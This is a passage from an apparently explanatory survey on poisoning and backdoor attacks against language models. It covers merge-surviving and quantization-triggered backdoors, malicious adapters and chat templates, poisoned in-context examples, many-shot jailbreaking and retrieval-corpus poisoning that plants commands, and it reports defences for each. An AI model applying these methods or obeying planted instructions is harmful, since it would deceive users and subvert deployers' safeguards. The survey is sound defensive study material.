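*W*<sub>merged</sub> = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *λ*[(*W*<sub>1</sub> − *W*<sub>0</sub>) + (*W*<sub>2</sub> − *W*<sub>0</sub>)]

The differences in round brackets are what fine-tuning changed. The scaling factor *λ* is usually below 1 so that the changes don't overwhelm the base model or each other.

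Scaling also weakens an ordinary backdoor. Suppose a trigger adds 10 points to the score for the attacker's label, which needs 6 extra points to win. With *λ* = 0.3, merging scales the attacker's changes to 30 per cent, so the trigger might add only about 3 points. Real networks don't scale this neatly, and the other model's changes can also interfere. The attacker usually doesn't know *λ* or which other models the victim will include.

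*BadMerging* (2024) showed that an attacker could overcome this in image classification by contributing a single fine-tuned model. The attacker first uses the pretrained weights to design a trigger, a small patch on the image, that has some effect even when the merged model retains little of the attacker's model. They then train the backdoor on blends of the internal features of a clean model and a poisoned one, to prepare it for merges in different proportions.

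Later attacks extended this to language models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes Merge Hijacking, which adds a sparse set of weight changes that survive merging and are triggered by particular words. The paper's own attack, TrojanMerge, uses no trigger. It aims to break the merged model's safety training, even though the original models appear safe.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that survive merging from backdoors that merging creates. MergeBackdoor, an earlier attack of the second kind, split a backdoor across several models that were each harmless on their own, so the attacker had to supply more than one of the models being merged. The 2026 paper studies the harder case, in which the attacker supplies only one apparently safe model and has no control over the others.

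### Adapters that change in company

The most common adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The developer trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, while leaving the model's large table of weights *W* unchanged, and the model then uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many. The files are small enough that people share them freely and load several at once.

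A malicious adapter can keep much of its effect when combined with others. *LoRATK* (2024) describes an experiment in which a programming adapter carrying a backdoor was merged with a clean mathematics adapter, and the backdoor still inserted the attacker's content 55 per cent of the time. The trigger can also be ordinary language. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes an adapter for image generators whose backdoor responds to a common adjective next to a harmless trigger word.

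Other adapters are harmless until they are loaded with a particular partner. *LoRango* (2026) describes such a pair for image generators. Each adapter contains parts that roughly cancel each other out until the other adapter is loaded. Together, the pair produced the attacker's chosen image in 97.9 per cent of tests on one generator and 98.7 per cent on another, compared with 2.8 to 4.6 per cent when the adapters were loaded individually.

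*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines adapters with quantization. The attacker does not alter the base model, which comes from a source the victim trusts. Because the base model is public, the attacker can calculate how quantization will change its weights. The attacker trains the adapter to give correct answers with the original base model and answers the attacker has chosen with several quantized versions of it.

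One such adapter, for content moderation, labelled 7.3 per cent of the targeted unsafe requests as safe when used with the full-precision base, the same rate as the clean adapter. With five kinds of 4-bit quantization, the rate was 48 to 94 per cent. Similar attacks on adapters for financial sentiment and for choosing software functions succeeded at least 88 per cent of the time.

The attack also worked in 40 to 78 per cent of cases with 4-bit compression software that the attacker had not trained for. With 8-bit compression, which usually changes the weights less, it worked in 12 to 16 per cent of cases. Merging the adapter into the base model before compression, as some users do, weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it. The moderation attack's average success rate fell from 75 to 54 per cent.

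### Files beside the weights

A chat model needs its input in a particular format, with markers showing where each message begins and ends. The software arranges the system prompt and messages in this format using a chat template, a short piece of text that usually includes some simple program logic. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that a GGUF file contains the template alongside the weights, and the software loads it automatically. Anyone who can edit the file can change the template without access to the training or the victim's computer.

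*BadTemplate* (2026) uses the chat template to add a hidden instruction after the system prompt. The user sees an ordinary conversation, but the model's input always includes the attacker's instruction. Templates can include conditions, so an attacker could also make the instruction appear only when a message contains a certain phrase. This would act as a backdoor even though the weights are unchanged. Replacing the template would remove it, but inspecting or retraining the weights would not.

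Model files can also contain ordinary malicious software. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that researchers have found files on public sites that use an older format, "pickle", and run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads them. The usual defences are malware scanners and safetensors, a format that stores the weights without executable code. These protect the computer from malicious code in the file, but they can't detect whether the weights make the model behave badly.

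### Who sets off the attack?

The attacker has often finished work before the decisive step, and someone else carries it out.

| Step | Who usually does it | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple quantization | The user, when loading the model | A full-precision model, or an adapter for one |
| GGUF quantization | Often a volunteer, who uploads the result for others | A full-precision model |
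| Pruning | The user | An unpruned model |
| Merging | Whoever wants to combine the models | One or more of the ingredients |
| Attaching adapters | The user | One or more adapters |
| Packaging with a chat template | The attacker | A complete model file |

These steps can be so routine that people don't think of them as changing the model. *AGENTQ* (2026), which applies quantization attacks to tool-using agents, notes that popular software lets users apply 4-bit compression with a single setting. With the GGUF file format, a volunteer may convert a malicious model in good faith and publish it under their own name, so checking the uploader's reputation reveals little about the attacker.

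*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. Outsiders must guess how victims will compress a model, so they target common settings, while insiders at a vendor or integrator already know the method. In both cases, the attack depends on people testing the model at full precision before compressing it.

Most of these attacks can reasonably be called training attacks, as NIST does with an adapter that carries a backdoor, because the attacker fine-tunes a model or an adapter and the misbehaviour comes from what that training put into the weights. But the attacker does the training and the victim may never train anything, so advice to screen the training data doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model or adapter.

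Attacks that take effect when the victim compresses the model don't fit the deployment category well either. The victim may compress the model on the machine that will run it, just before the first prompt, but the attacker doesn't have to send any hostile input once the model is in use. An attack through the chat template fits neither the training nor the deployment category, since nobody has to train anything and the hostile text is in place before the first conversation.

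Distribution fits better as the stage of entry, provided it includes the changes people make to a model before running it. The harm still appears during use. For a quantization attack, the classification also needs to record the step that activates it, because the file was harmless when it arrived. A cryptographic signature could prove that the full-precision file is the one its publisher released, but that file would still become malicious when compressed.

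### Testing and repairing the version that will run

The most direct defence is to test the model after it has been compressed or merged. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues recommended that users and model-sharing sites do this, and reported that such sites did no thorough testing of this kind.

Li, Zhu and colleagues turned the advice into a paired audit for adapters. The defender runs the same test inputs through the adapter twice, once with the full-precision base and once with the quantized one. For each type of input, the defender measures how often a right answer becomes wrong, and rejects the adapter if the share exceeds a limit. In tests on three tasks and five quantization methods, the audit caught the attacked adapter every time in 14 of the 15 combinations and 99 per cent of the time in the other. It wrongly rejected clean adapters in at most 4 per cent of trials.

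Those tests included many examples of the decisions under attack. An attack on a much narrower subject could go undetected if the test inputs didn't cover it. The defender also has to repeat the audit whenever the compression settings change.

Another defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantization. This pushes some of them out of the ranges the attacker chose, so they round differently. In the 2024 experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised one attacked model's rate of secure code after 8-bit quantization from 18.5 to 97.5 per cent, with no loss of programming ability. A tenth as much noise raised it only to 32.6 per cent, and ten times as much ruined the model's programming ability. In the GGUF experiments, the right amount differed from model to model. A defender who doesn't know what the attack does can't easily tell when they have added enough.

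Noise is also much less effective against a newer attack, outlier injection. Simple quantization divides each block by its largest weight, so an attacker can plant one enormous weight that makes the others round to zero. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, compared defences against it in eight test configurations:

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 58.7% |
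| QVec, which counteracts the shift in the weights | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard, which learns different rounding choices | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0.3% |

ReQOR relies on the fact that the attacker had to make the full-precision model behave well. It runs the compressed model on 50 harmless prompts and, at each layer, compares the outputs of the full-precision and compressed weights for the same input. It then finds the main patterns in the differences and adds an adapter to correct them. The small version uses about 3 per cent more memory than the compressed model, while the full version uses about 74 per cent more, which loses much of the memory saved by compression.

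The full correction cut the average success rate of the three older types of quantization attack to below 4 per cent in most settings and to 11.3 per cent in the worst. Seo and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who designs the model to look normal on harmless prompts. The correction also requires the full-precision weights, so it can't help someone who has only a compressed file.

Defences against pruning attacks had mixed results. Pruning methods use sample text to determine which weights matter, and Egashira and colleagues tried replacing ordinary text with harmful requests and refusals. With SparseGPT, this cut compliance with harmful requests to below 4 per cent in all three models they tested, but lowered general benchmark scores by about 3 to 4 points. With Wanda, it made almost no difference. Fine-tuning the pruned model on a mixture of general examples and refusals brought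 compliance close to zero within five training steps. General examples alone did not help, so the defender needs to know what kind of misbehaviour to correct.

The same is partly true of adapters. Li, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their attacked adapters on the quantized base with up to 256 trusted examples per task, which cut average attack success to between 0 and 6 per cent. Removing the smallest 30 per cent of each adapter's weights left average attack success at 68 per cent or more.

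A sharing site has too many combinations to test if adapters are harmful only when loaded together. A collection of 100 adapters has 4,950 possible pairs, and loading three at once or compressing the base model adds more cases. The person who loads a particular set can test it much more easily, since they only have to check one combination.

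## Why can text read at run time act like training data?

A spam filter learns from one set of emails and then judges another. A language model can learn from examples and judge a new one while responding to a single prompt. Suppose a prompt contains five film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, followed by a sixth with no label. The model will usually label the sixth as positive or negative too, although nobody has trained it on the task and its weights don't change. An outsider who wrote one of the five reviews has influenced what the model learned, much as a spammer does by getting email into a filter's training data.

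### The causative game inside one prompt

Barreno and colleagues described attacks on training as a game in which the attacker influences the training data before the classifier exists. In-context learning has the same parts as this game.

| Part of the game | Spam filter | Language model with examples in its context |
|---|---|---|
| Learning procedure, *H* | The training program | The frozen network |
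| Training data, *X* | Past emails with labels | The examples in the context |
| Classifier, *f* = *H*(*X*) | The trained filter | The behaviour the model settles on after reading the examples |
| Evaluation data, *E* | New emails | The question that follows the examples |
| Poisoner's move | Sending email that the filter will train on | Writing part of the context |

In the formal game, *H* is a function that takes a set of labelled examples and returns a classifier. A frozen network fits that definition. Holding the examples at the start of the prompt fixed gives a function from questions to answers, and changing an example can give a different function.

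Whether the attack is exploratory or causative therefore depends on what one calls the classifier. If the network is *f*, the attack is exploratory, like a misspelled spam message, because the weights were final before the attacker wrote anything. If the network is *H*, the attack is causative, because the attacker acts before *f* exists. The first description is correct about the weights, but the second explains why the attacker's text can change how the model treats other people's text. Unlike marks on a stop sign, which affect only that sign, a poisoned example can change the answer to a question the attacker has never seen.

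### One bad example in a linear model

The simplest case is a learner that predicts a number *y* from a number *x* by multiplying by a weight, *w*. Its error on *N* examples is

*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*w x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)²

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes *w* in the direction that reduces this error. One step with learning rate *η* changes it by −(*η*/*N*) Σ (*w x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)*x*<sub>*i*</sub>. Starting from *w* = 0, the result is

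*w* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>

When *η* = 1, the learner might see the examples (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which all follow the rule *y* = 2*x*. Each product *xy* is 2, so *w* = 8/4 = 2, and the learner predicts 6 when *x* is 3. If an attacker adds the example (1, −18), the sum of the products falls to −10 and the number of examples rises to five, so *w* = −2 and the prediction becomes −6.

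A label of −18 looks odd beside labels of 2 and −2. The attacker could instead use (−9, 2), which has an ordinary label and an odd input, and *w* would still be −2. Adding clean examples makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. With 100 clean examples of this kind, the attacker needs a label of −402 to get the same result.

Limiting the labels helps much more. If the application rejects any label outside the range −2 to 2, the attacker's best example at *x* = 1 is (1, −2), and making *w* negative takes more than four of them, over half of all the examples. A learner that calculated *y*/*x* for each example and took the median would ignore the original attack altogether, because the five values would be 2, 2, 2, 2 and −18, and the median would still be 2. The weakness comes from averaging the examples without removing outliers.

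In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues proved a more general version for a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. After the network was trained on problems like this one, but with many input numbers, an attacker could make it give any prediction by replacing one example. The attacker could make either the input or the label look typical, as in the toy case.

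### Do transformers learn by gradient descent?

A transformer contains attention layers, which compare each token with others in the context and add in information from the ones that match. This can produce the same answer as the linear learner without ever calculating *w*. For a new input of 3, multiply it by each clean example's input to get 3, −3, 3 and −3. Multiply these matches by the labels, and every result is 6, so the average is 6. In symbols, for a new input *x*<sub>q</sub>,

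*w x*<sub>q</sub> = (*η*/*N*) Σ *y*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>q</sub>)

The left side describes learning a weight and then using it. The right side describes comparing the question with each example and combining the labels, which an attention layer can do.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out weights that make a single attention layer perform exactly this step. They simplified the layer by leaving out softmax, the operation that turns match scores into shares adding up to one. They then trained such layers on randomly generated problems, mostly with ten examples each, to see what weights training would produce. The trained layers were as accurate as one step of gradient descent and made almost the same predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues expected this to explain only a limited part of how full-sized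 transformers learn from context.

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to language models. After removing softmax, they could write an attention layer's output as (*W*<sub>0</sub> + Δ*W*)*q*, where *q* represents the current token, *W*<sub>0</sub> depends on the question and Δ*W* on the examples. They called in-context learning "implicit finetuning" and compared it with real fine-tuning on the same examples, using six classification tasks and models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters.

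In-context learning also corrected 86 per cent of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model, and 89 per cent in the larger one. This overlap is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because in-context learning was usually much more accurate than fine-tuning and would have got many of those questions right anyway. Dai and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two methods moved the attention layers' outputs. The average similarity was 0.19 and 0.23 for the two models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Random changes scored about zero, so the two methods are related but far from identical.

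A more recent result needs no assumption about gradient descent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied an attention layer followed by an ordinary network layer with weights *W*. Suppose the attention layer outputs 2 for a token on its own and 3 when the context is present, and the next layer multiplies by 4. With the context, the result is 12. Without the context, a weight of 6 would give the same result, so the context has the same effect as adding 2 to the weight. In general, the equivalent change for a token *x* and context *C* is

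Δ*W* = *W*(*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*))*A*(*x*)<sup>T</sup> / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

where *A* is the attention layer's output, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. The computer never calculates this change, and the stored weights stay the same. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to later layers and to a more realistic network design, and checked it on simple regression problems.

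The formula shows that context can do what a change to the weights would do, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything. It works for any text and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. The equivalent change also differs from token to token, so no single edited model would behave the same way throughout. Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is partly algebra, since any series of additions to the weights can be written that way.

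Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that the theory applies to real language models. They made three main objections:

- The supporting experiments trained networks specifically to learn from lists of examples, while language models train on ordinary text.
- The hand-built weights are mostly zeros. At the size of LLaMa-7B, a Meta model, more than 99.99 per cent of the numbers in some weight tables would have to be zero, and in the real model far fewer are close to it.
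- Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but the order of examples in a prompt can change a model's answer.

The third objection is weaker against Dai and colleagues, who fine-tuned on one example at a time, because the order of examples affects that kind of fine-tuning too. But Shen and colleagues tested two such methods on LLaMa-7B and still found that their sensitivity to order differed from that of in-context learning. They concluded that the equivalence was an open hypothesis.

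Attacks can also test whether two systems learn in the same way. If they do, an attack designed for one should work on the other. Anwar and colleagues calculated attacks for a learner that takes one gradient step and tried them on transformers built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The attacks caused large errors but did not produce the attacker's chosen predictions. Attacks also transferred poorly between larger transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, so even two networks with the same design and training may learn from context in different ways.

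A rival theory holds that in in-context learning, the model uses the examples in a prompt to infer which of the patterns it learned in pretraining applies. Suppose the model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the labels in a prompt mean the opposite of what they normally do, and each reversed example is four times as likely if that is true as if it is false. After five reversed examples, the chance is about even (4<sup>5</sup> is 1,024). In this account, the attacker supplies misleading evidence about the task, and the model draws a reasonable conclusion from it.

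The theories matter less for classifying attacks than for calculating the best one, because the causative game requires only that the attacker's examples affect *f*, whatever procedure *H* uses.

### Poisoned demonstrations

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, tested such attacks on language models. In their set-up, an application picks five labelled examples at random from a pool and puts them before each question. The attacker can edit examples in the pool but doesn't know the test questions, the model or the layout of the prompt. All the labels stay correct. The attacker may replace up to five words with synonyms, change up to five characters, or add up to five tokens at the end.

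The researchers chose edits by their effect on a model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates internally as it reads. They measured how far each possible edit moved the hidden states in every layer. They then picked the edit that moved even the least affected layer a long way, because earlier tests had shown that disturbing all the layers did more damage than disturbing one.

The table shows accuracy on film reviews after the whole pool had been edited. The edits were designed on Llama2-7B because GPT-4's internals could not be inspected.

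| Examples in the prompt | Llama2-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Random labels | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Synonyms | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| Changed characters | 26.8% | 86.1% |
| Added tokens | 20.4% | 82.3% |

The task has two possible labels, so guessing would be right about half the time. Llama2-7B did much worse than that, which means the edited examples misled it. GPT-4 lost only 9 to 14 points.

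Random labels did surprisingly little harm. An ordinary classifier trained on them would learn nothing useful, even though half of them would be right by chance. The models had evidently learned much of the task in pretraining, as the rival theory predicts. But when Llama2-7B sorted messages into four emotions, random labels cut its accuracy from 73.1 to 43.6 per cent.

An attacker who can edit only part of the pool does less damage. Editing 10 per cent of the film reviews reduced Llama2-7B's accuracy by more than 7 points, and editing 20 per cent reduced it by 15 points. If each prompt used five randomly picked reviews, about 41 per cent of prompts would contain at least one edited review with 10 per cent of the pool edited, and 67 per cent would with 20 per cent edited.

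As a defence, He and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the examples before use. This raised accuracy from 20.4 to 80.2 per cent when the attack added tokens, because a rewrite tends to drop them. Accuracy rose only to 52.1 per cent when the attack used synonyms, because the rewritten text kept much of the altered meaning.

Demonstrations can also install a backdoor. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that adds an ordinary sentence about watching a 3D film to some of the negative reviews in a prompt. The labels are correct, but the model learns to connect the sentence with a negative label and can then misjudge a favourable review that contains it. The sentence acts as a trigger, like the white square in image recognition, but the attack doesn't change the model's weights. It requires that the attacker control the examples and that users can only submit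 questions, so it fits a dishonest application developer better than an outsider.

The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* classifies both attacks as data poisoning even though they happen at inference. Neither would count under NIST's narrower definition.

### Many examples and narrow examples

Examples in a prompt can show a model how to behave as well as how to label inputs. In many-shot jailbreaking, a user fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The user then adds their own harmful request. With enough exchanges, the model may continue the pattern and comply, despite its safety training.

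*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that the attack strengthens with the number of examples, following a power law. If *p* is the probability of the harmful answer and *n* is the number of examples, then −log *p* falls roughly in proportion to *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *α* is a constant for the model and the type of request. Anil and colleagues had already found this pattern in several models, and the 2025 paper found it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For example, if *α* were 0.5, using four times as many examples would halve −log *p*. If −log *p* fell from 4 to 2, the probability of the harmful answer would rise from about 2 to 14 per cent.

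Honest users also benefit from a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reviews research in which performance on ordinary tasks kept improving as prompts grew, with as many as 2,000 examples in some experiments and a million tokens in others. A developer who stopped a model from learning from long lists of examples would remove that benefit.

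These examples show the attacker's chosen behaviour directly. Fine-tuning can also spread bad behaviour well beyond the examples, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers who discovered this could not reproduce it with examples in a prompt. A 2025 report later found that narrow examples in context could cause broad misbehaviour, and *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) investigated when this happens. Broad misbehaviour increased when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, and harmful content alone was not enough. The effect also depended on the model, the content and where in the conversation the answers appeared to come from.

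*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of making four models misbehave: fine-tuning on insecure code, a system prompt telling the model to be evil, and a prompt with eight openly evil answers to general questions. Each model then answered a wide range of ordinary questions, and another model scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 100. The average was 28 after fine-tuning, 50 with the system prompt and 17 with the eight examples.

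Fine-tuned models behaved worse on questions that were closer to the insecure-code data in the original model's hidden states. The correlation between a question's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.75. With the eight examples in the prompt instead, the correlation was +0.43 and varied widely between models. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour differently from prompting.

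The comparison is not fully direct because the two methods used different data. The fine-tuning data was code, while the examples in the prompt were answers to general questions. The researchers measured distance from the code in both cases, so a question far from the code may have been close to the examples in the prompt. A fairer test would use the same examples for fine-tuning and for the prompt, and measure distance from those.

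### Examples, facts and instructions

Text in the context can steer a model by giving it examples, information or instructions. Suppose an attacker wants the financial assistant described earlier to recommend a particular fund. The attacker could plant past customer questions with answers that all recommend the fund, and the model might follow the pattern with a new customer. A false report that the fund earned 20 per cent last year might have the same result, because the model would use the figure in its answer. The attacker could also plant a sentence telling the assistant to recommend the fund.

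| Role of the text | What the model does with it | What a defender could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Infers a pattern and applies it to a new case | An unusual pattern across several items |
| Facts | Uses a statement to answer a question | A claim that other sources contradict |
| Instructions | Carries out a request | A command in text that should contain only data |

The model learns in the strict sense only from examples, because it infers a rule from them and applies it to a case that none of them covered. To use a fact, it only has to find and repeat a statement. It can follow an instruction because post-training has already taught it to do so, and the text only specifies the action. The wider term, inference-time poisoning, covers false facts as well as bad examples, but the causative game properly describes only the examples.

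The formula from Dherin and colleagues applies equally to all three roles, so it can't distinguish between them, but they can call for different defences. The backdoor in the film reviews contains no command and no false label, so neither a filter for hidden instructions nor a person checking the labels would catch it. Rewriting the reviews might also leave the trigger in place, because the added sentence is ordinary.

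The same text can also act differently depending on how the prompt presents it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, harmful answers worked as examples when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, and more like facts when it presented them as evidence to consult. If an attacker plants a record of past conversations, its effect may therefore depend on how the application introduces it.

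Facts in the context can also change a model's behaviour more broadly. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes experiments with harmless facts about a historical figure whom the text does not name. Fine-tuning a model on such facts can make it adopt that person's character on unrelated subjects, and the post reports that putting them in the context can sometimes have the same effect. The in-context effect did not appear with three other datasets from the original fine-tuning research, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) examines a simpler problem, in which true statements placed before a question lead the model to a wrong answer. Checking that every statement is true would not prevent either effect.

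### Where the comparison with training fails

The first difference is that an attacker who works through the context has to get the text in front of the model again for each task, unless the application keeps it in an archive or in saved memories.

The attacker's share of the data is also much larger in a prompt than in training. The 250 documents that gave a 13-billion-parameter model a backdoor were 0.00016 per cent of its training text, but one poisoned example in a prompt with five examples is 20 per cent. Kearns and Li proved that if an attacker controls each example with a probability of 20 per cent, no learner that relies only on those examples can guarantee an error rate below 25 per cent. A language model can also draw on its pretraining, which may be why GPT-4 still classified more than 80 per cent of film reviews correctly when all five examples were poisoned.

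In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the proportion of examples an attacker changed mattered more than the number. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on regression problems with 20 input variables and usually 40 examples each. A longer context made the models more resistant when the attacker changed a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker changed a fixed proportion. Souly and colleagues found that number mattered more than proportion in pretraining, probably because clean documents seldom contradict a backdoor. In the regression experiments, all the clean examples supported the answer that the attack tried to change.

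A language model's prompt also lacks a firm boundary between text that acts as training data and text to be processed. The owner of a spam filter decides which emails it trains on and which it only classifies. Any text in a prompt can influence how the model treats the rest, so an email that an assistant is supposed to summarise can also act like a training example.

However, the defender still chooses *H* before the attacker acts. For in-context learning, *H* is a network that the developer can train to resist bad examples.

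Anwar and colleagues tried this by including poisoned examples in their models' training. Models trained against attacks on three examples also became much more resistant to attacks on seven. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start, and took 100,000 steps instead of 500,000. Accuracy on clean data fell slightly when the models trained against altered inputs and moderately when they trained against altered labels. These were small networks solving an artificial problem, so the method may not work as well in a chatbot.

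Developers can also train models to rank their sources, for example by giving a system prompt more authority than a web page. The classifiers in the Berkeley games could not do this, because *H* received labelled examples with no record of who had supplied each one. Ranking offers less protection if the attacker gets into a trusted source. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the poisoned reviews came from the application's own pool, so a model that ranked the application highly would have ranked them highly too.

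## Is poisoning a retrieval corpus a training attack or a deployment attack?

The film-review application that He and colleagues attacked picked its examples at random. Applications that use retrieval-augmented generation instead pick the text that most closely matches the user's question, so an attacker who writes a document for a particular question can get it into the prompt almost every time someone asks that question. Researchers call this corpus poisoning or knowledge poisoning. Nobody trains a model on the planted document, yet it can stay in an archive for months and mislead everyone who asks about its subject. Some taxonomies therefore classify the attack as poisoning, and others as an attack on a deployed system.

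### How a document gets into the prompt

Retrieval usually takes four steps, and the first two happen before anyone asks a question:

1. Software splits each document into short passages. For example, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, divided a 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.
2. A trained model called an encoder converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
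3. When a user asks a question, an encoder converts that into an embedding too, and the software scores each passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's.
4. The software puts the highest-scoring passages into the language model's context with the question, and the model uses them to answer.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "What did the company earn last quarter?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A common similarity score, the dot product, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The company's own announcement, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a news report at (1, 0) scores 0.8. An application that fetches two passages would put both in the prompt. If an attacker adds a false report at (0.7, 0.7), it scores 0.98 and replaces the news report.

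### Two conditions for a planted passage

Zou and colleagues showed that a planted passage must meet two conditions. It must score high enough for the software to retrieve it (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The two can conflict, since a copy of the question matches the question perfectly but contains no answer.

They solved this by writing the passage in two parts. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker can't see the archive, the encoder or the language model. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and has GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting that answer. If a language model given only this text doesn't produce the false answer, the attacker tries again. The attacker then puts the question in front of the text. For the question of who runs OpenAI, one planted passage described Tim Cook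 of Apple joining OpenAI as its chief executive.

The researchers tested the attack on three databases. Natural Questions had 2.7 million passages and HotpotQA had 5.2 million, both from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO had 8.8 million from web pages. For each database, they picked 100 questions and planted five passages per question. The application retrieved five passages for each answer. The table shows how often Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer, depending on what the planted passages contained.

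| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The false text alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| An instruction to give the false answer to that question | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| The question, then the false text | 97% | 99% | 91% |

A text containing only the question was always retrieved but almost never produced the attacker's answer. The false text alone could produce that answer, but on Natural Questions it filled only 48 per cent of the places in the prompt. Adding the question to the false text raised that share to 96 per cent. GPT-4 resisted the attack no better than PaLM 2 overall, giving the attacker's answer 92 to 97 per cent of the time.

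The attacker's five passages are about 0.0002 per cent of the Natural Questions database, but they made up almost everything the model read. When the application retrieved more than five passages, genuine ones filled the extra places and the success rate fell. The headline figures are therefore less informative about questions for which many good sources might be retrieved instead.

The experiments also assumed that the attacker could add passages to the database. Zou and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia, but that estimate was for snapshots used in training. An application that reads the live site would lose the false text as soon as a volunteer removed it.

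### Triggers, single documents and defences

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to guess the question. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, removed that requirement by planting one document that the software retrieves only when a question contains a chosen trigger, such as "LeBron James". Repeating the trigger many times in the document didn't work, because the passage never reached the top results. They instead searched for a string of tokens that minimises

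*L* = average of [sim(*P*, *q*) − sim(*P*, *q* + trigger)]

where *P* is the planted passage, *q* is an ordinary question and sim is the similarity score. If *P* scores 0.3 against a question without the trigger and 0.9 with it, that question contributes −0.6. A low value of *L* means that the passage stays out of other people's answers and appears when someone mentions the trigger.

The rest of the passage contains a command and a second optimised string that makes the model more likely to follow it. Depending on the command, the model might refuse to answer, express a hostile opinion about the person or brand, or reveal the other passages it had retrieved. The attacker needs access to an encoder and a language model to calculate these strings, but the researchers found that the strings also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose weights are private. They also attacked Chat with RTX, an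 Nvidia product that answers questions from the files on a user's computer, without knowing how it was built. An attacker could get a file onto such a computer by sending an email.

Later work has tried to make the attacks take less effort and harder to notice. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) plants a single document and targets questions that require several linked facts. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also allows one document per question, though its retrieval measure counts any planted document as a hit, even one written for a different question. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) adds a third condition to the original two, that the text should look natural to filters and human readers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attacks designed for a group of likely questions, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the exact wording.

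Simple defences did little against PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues had a model reword each question before the search, so that it no longer matched the copy of the question in the planted passages. This reduced the attack's success rate from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions and from 91 to 79 per cent on MS MARCO. Filtering out badly written text failed because GPT-4 had written the false passages well, and removing exact duplicates made no difference because the five passages were worded differently. Two more advanced retrieval systems, which check whether passages are relevant, still gave the attacker's answer 73 to 87 per cent of the time because the planted passages were relevant.

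The attack was weaker against an agent that ran its own searches, with success rates of 52 to 72 per cent. The agent's search terms may not match the question the attacker copied. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes a defence that looks for signs of a poisoned answer in the model's internal activations, which only someone running the model can inspect.

### The case for each label

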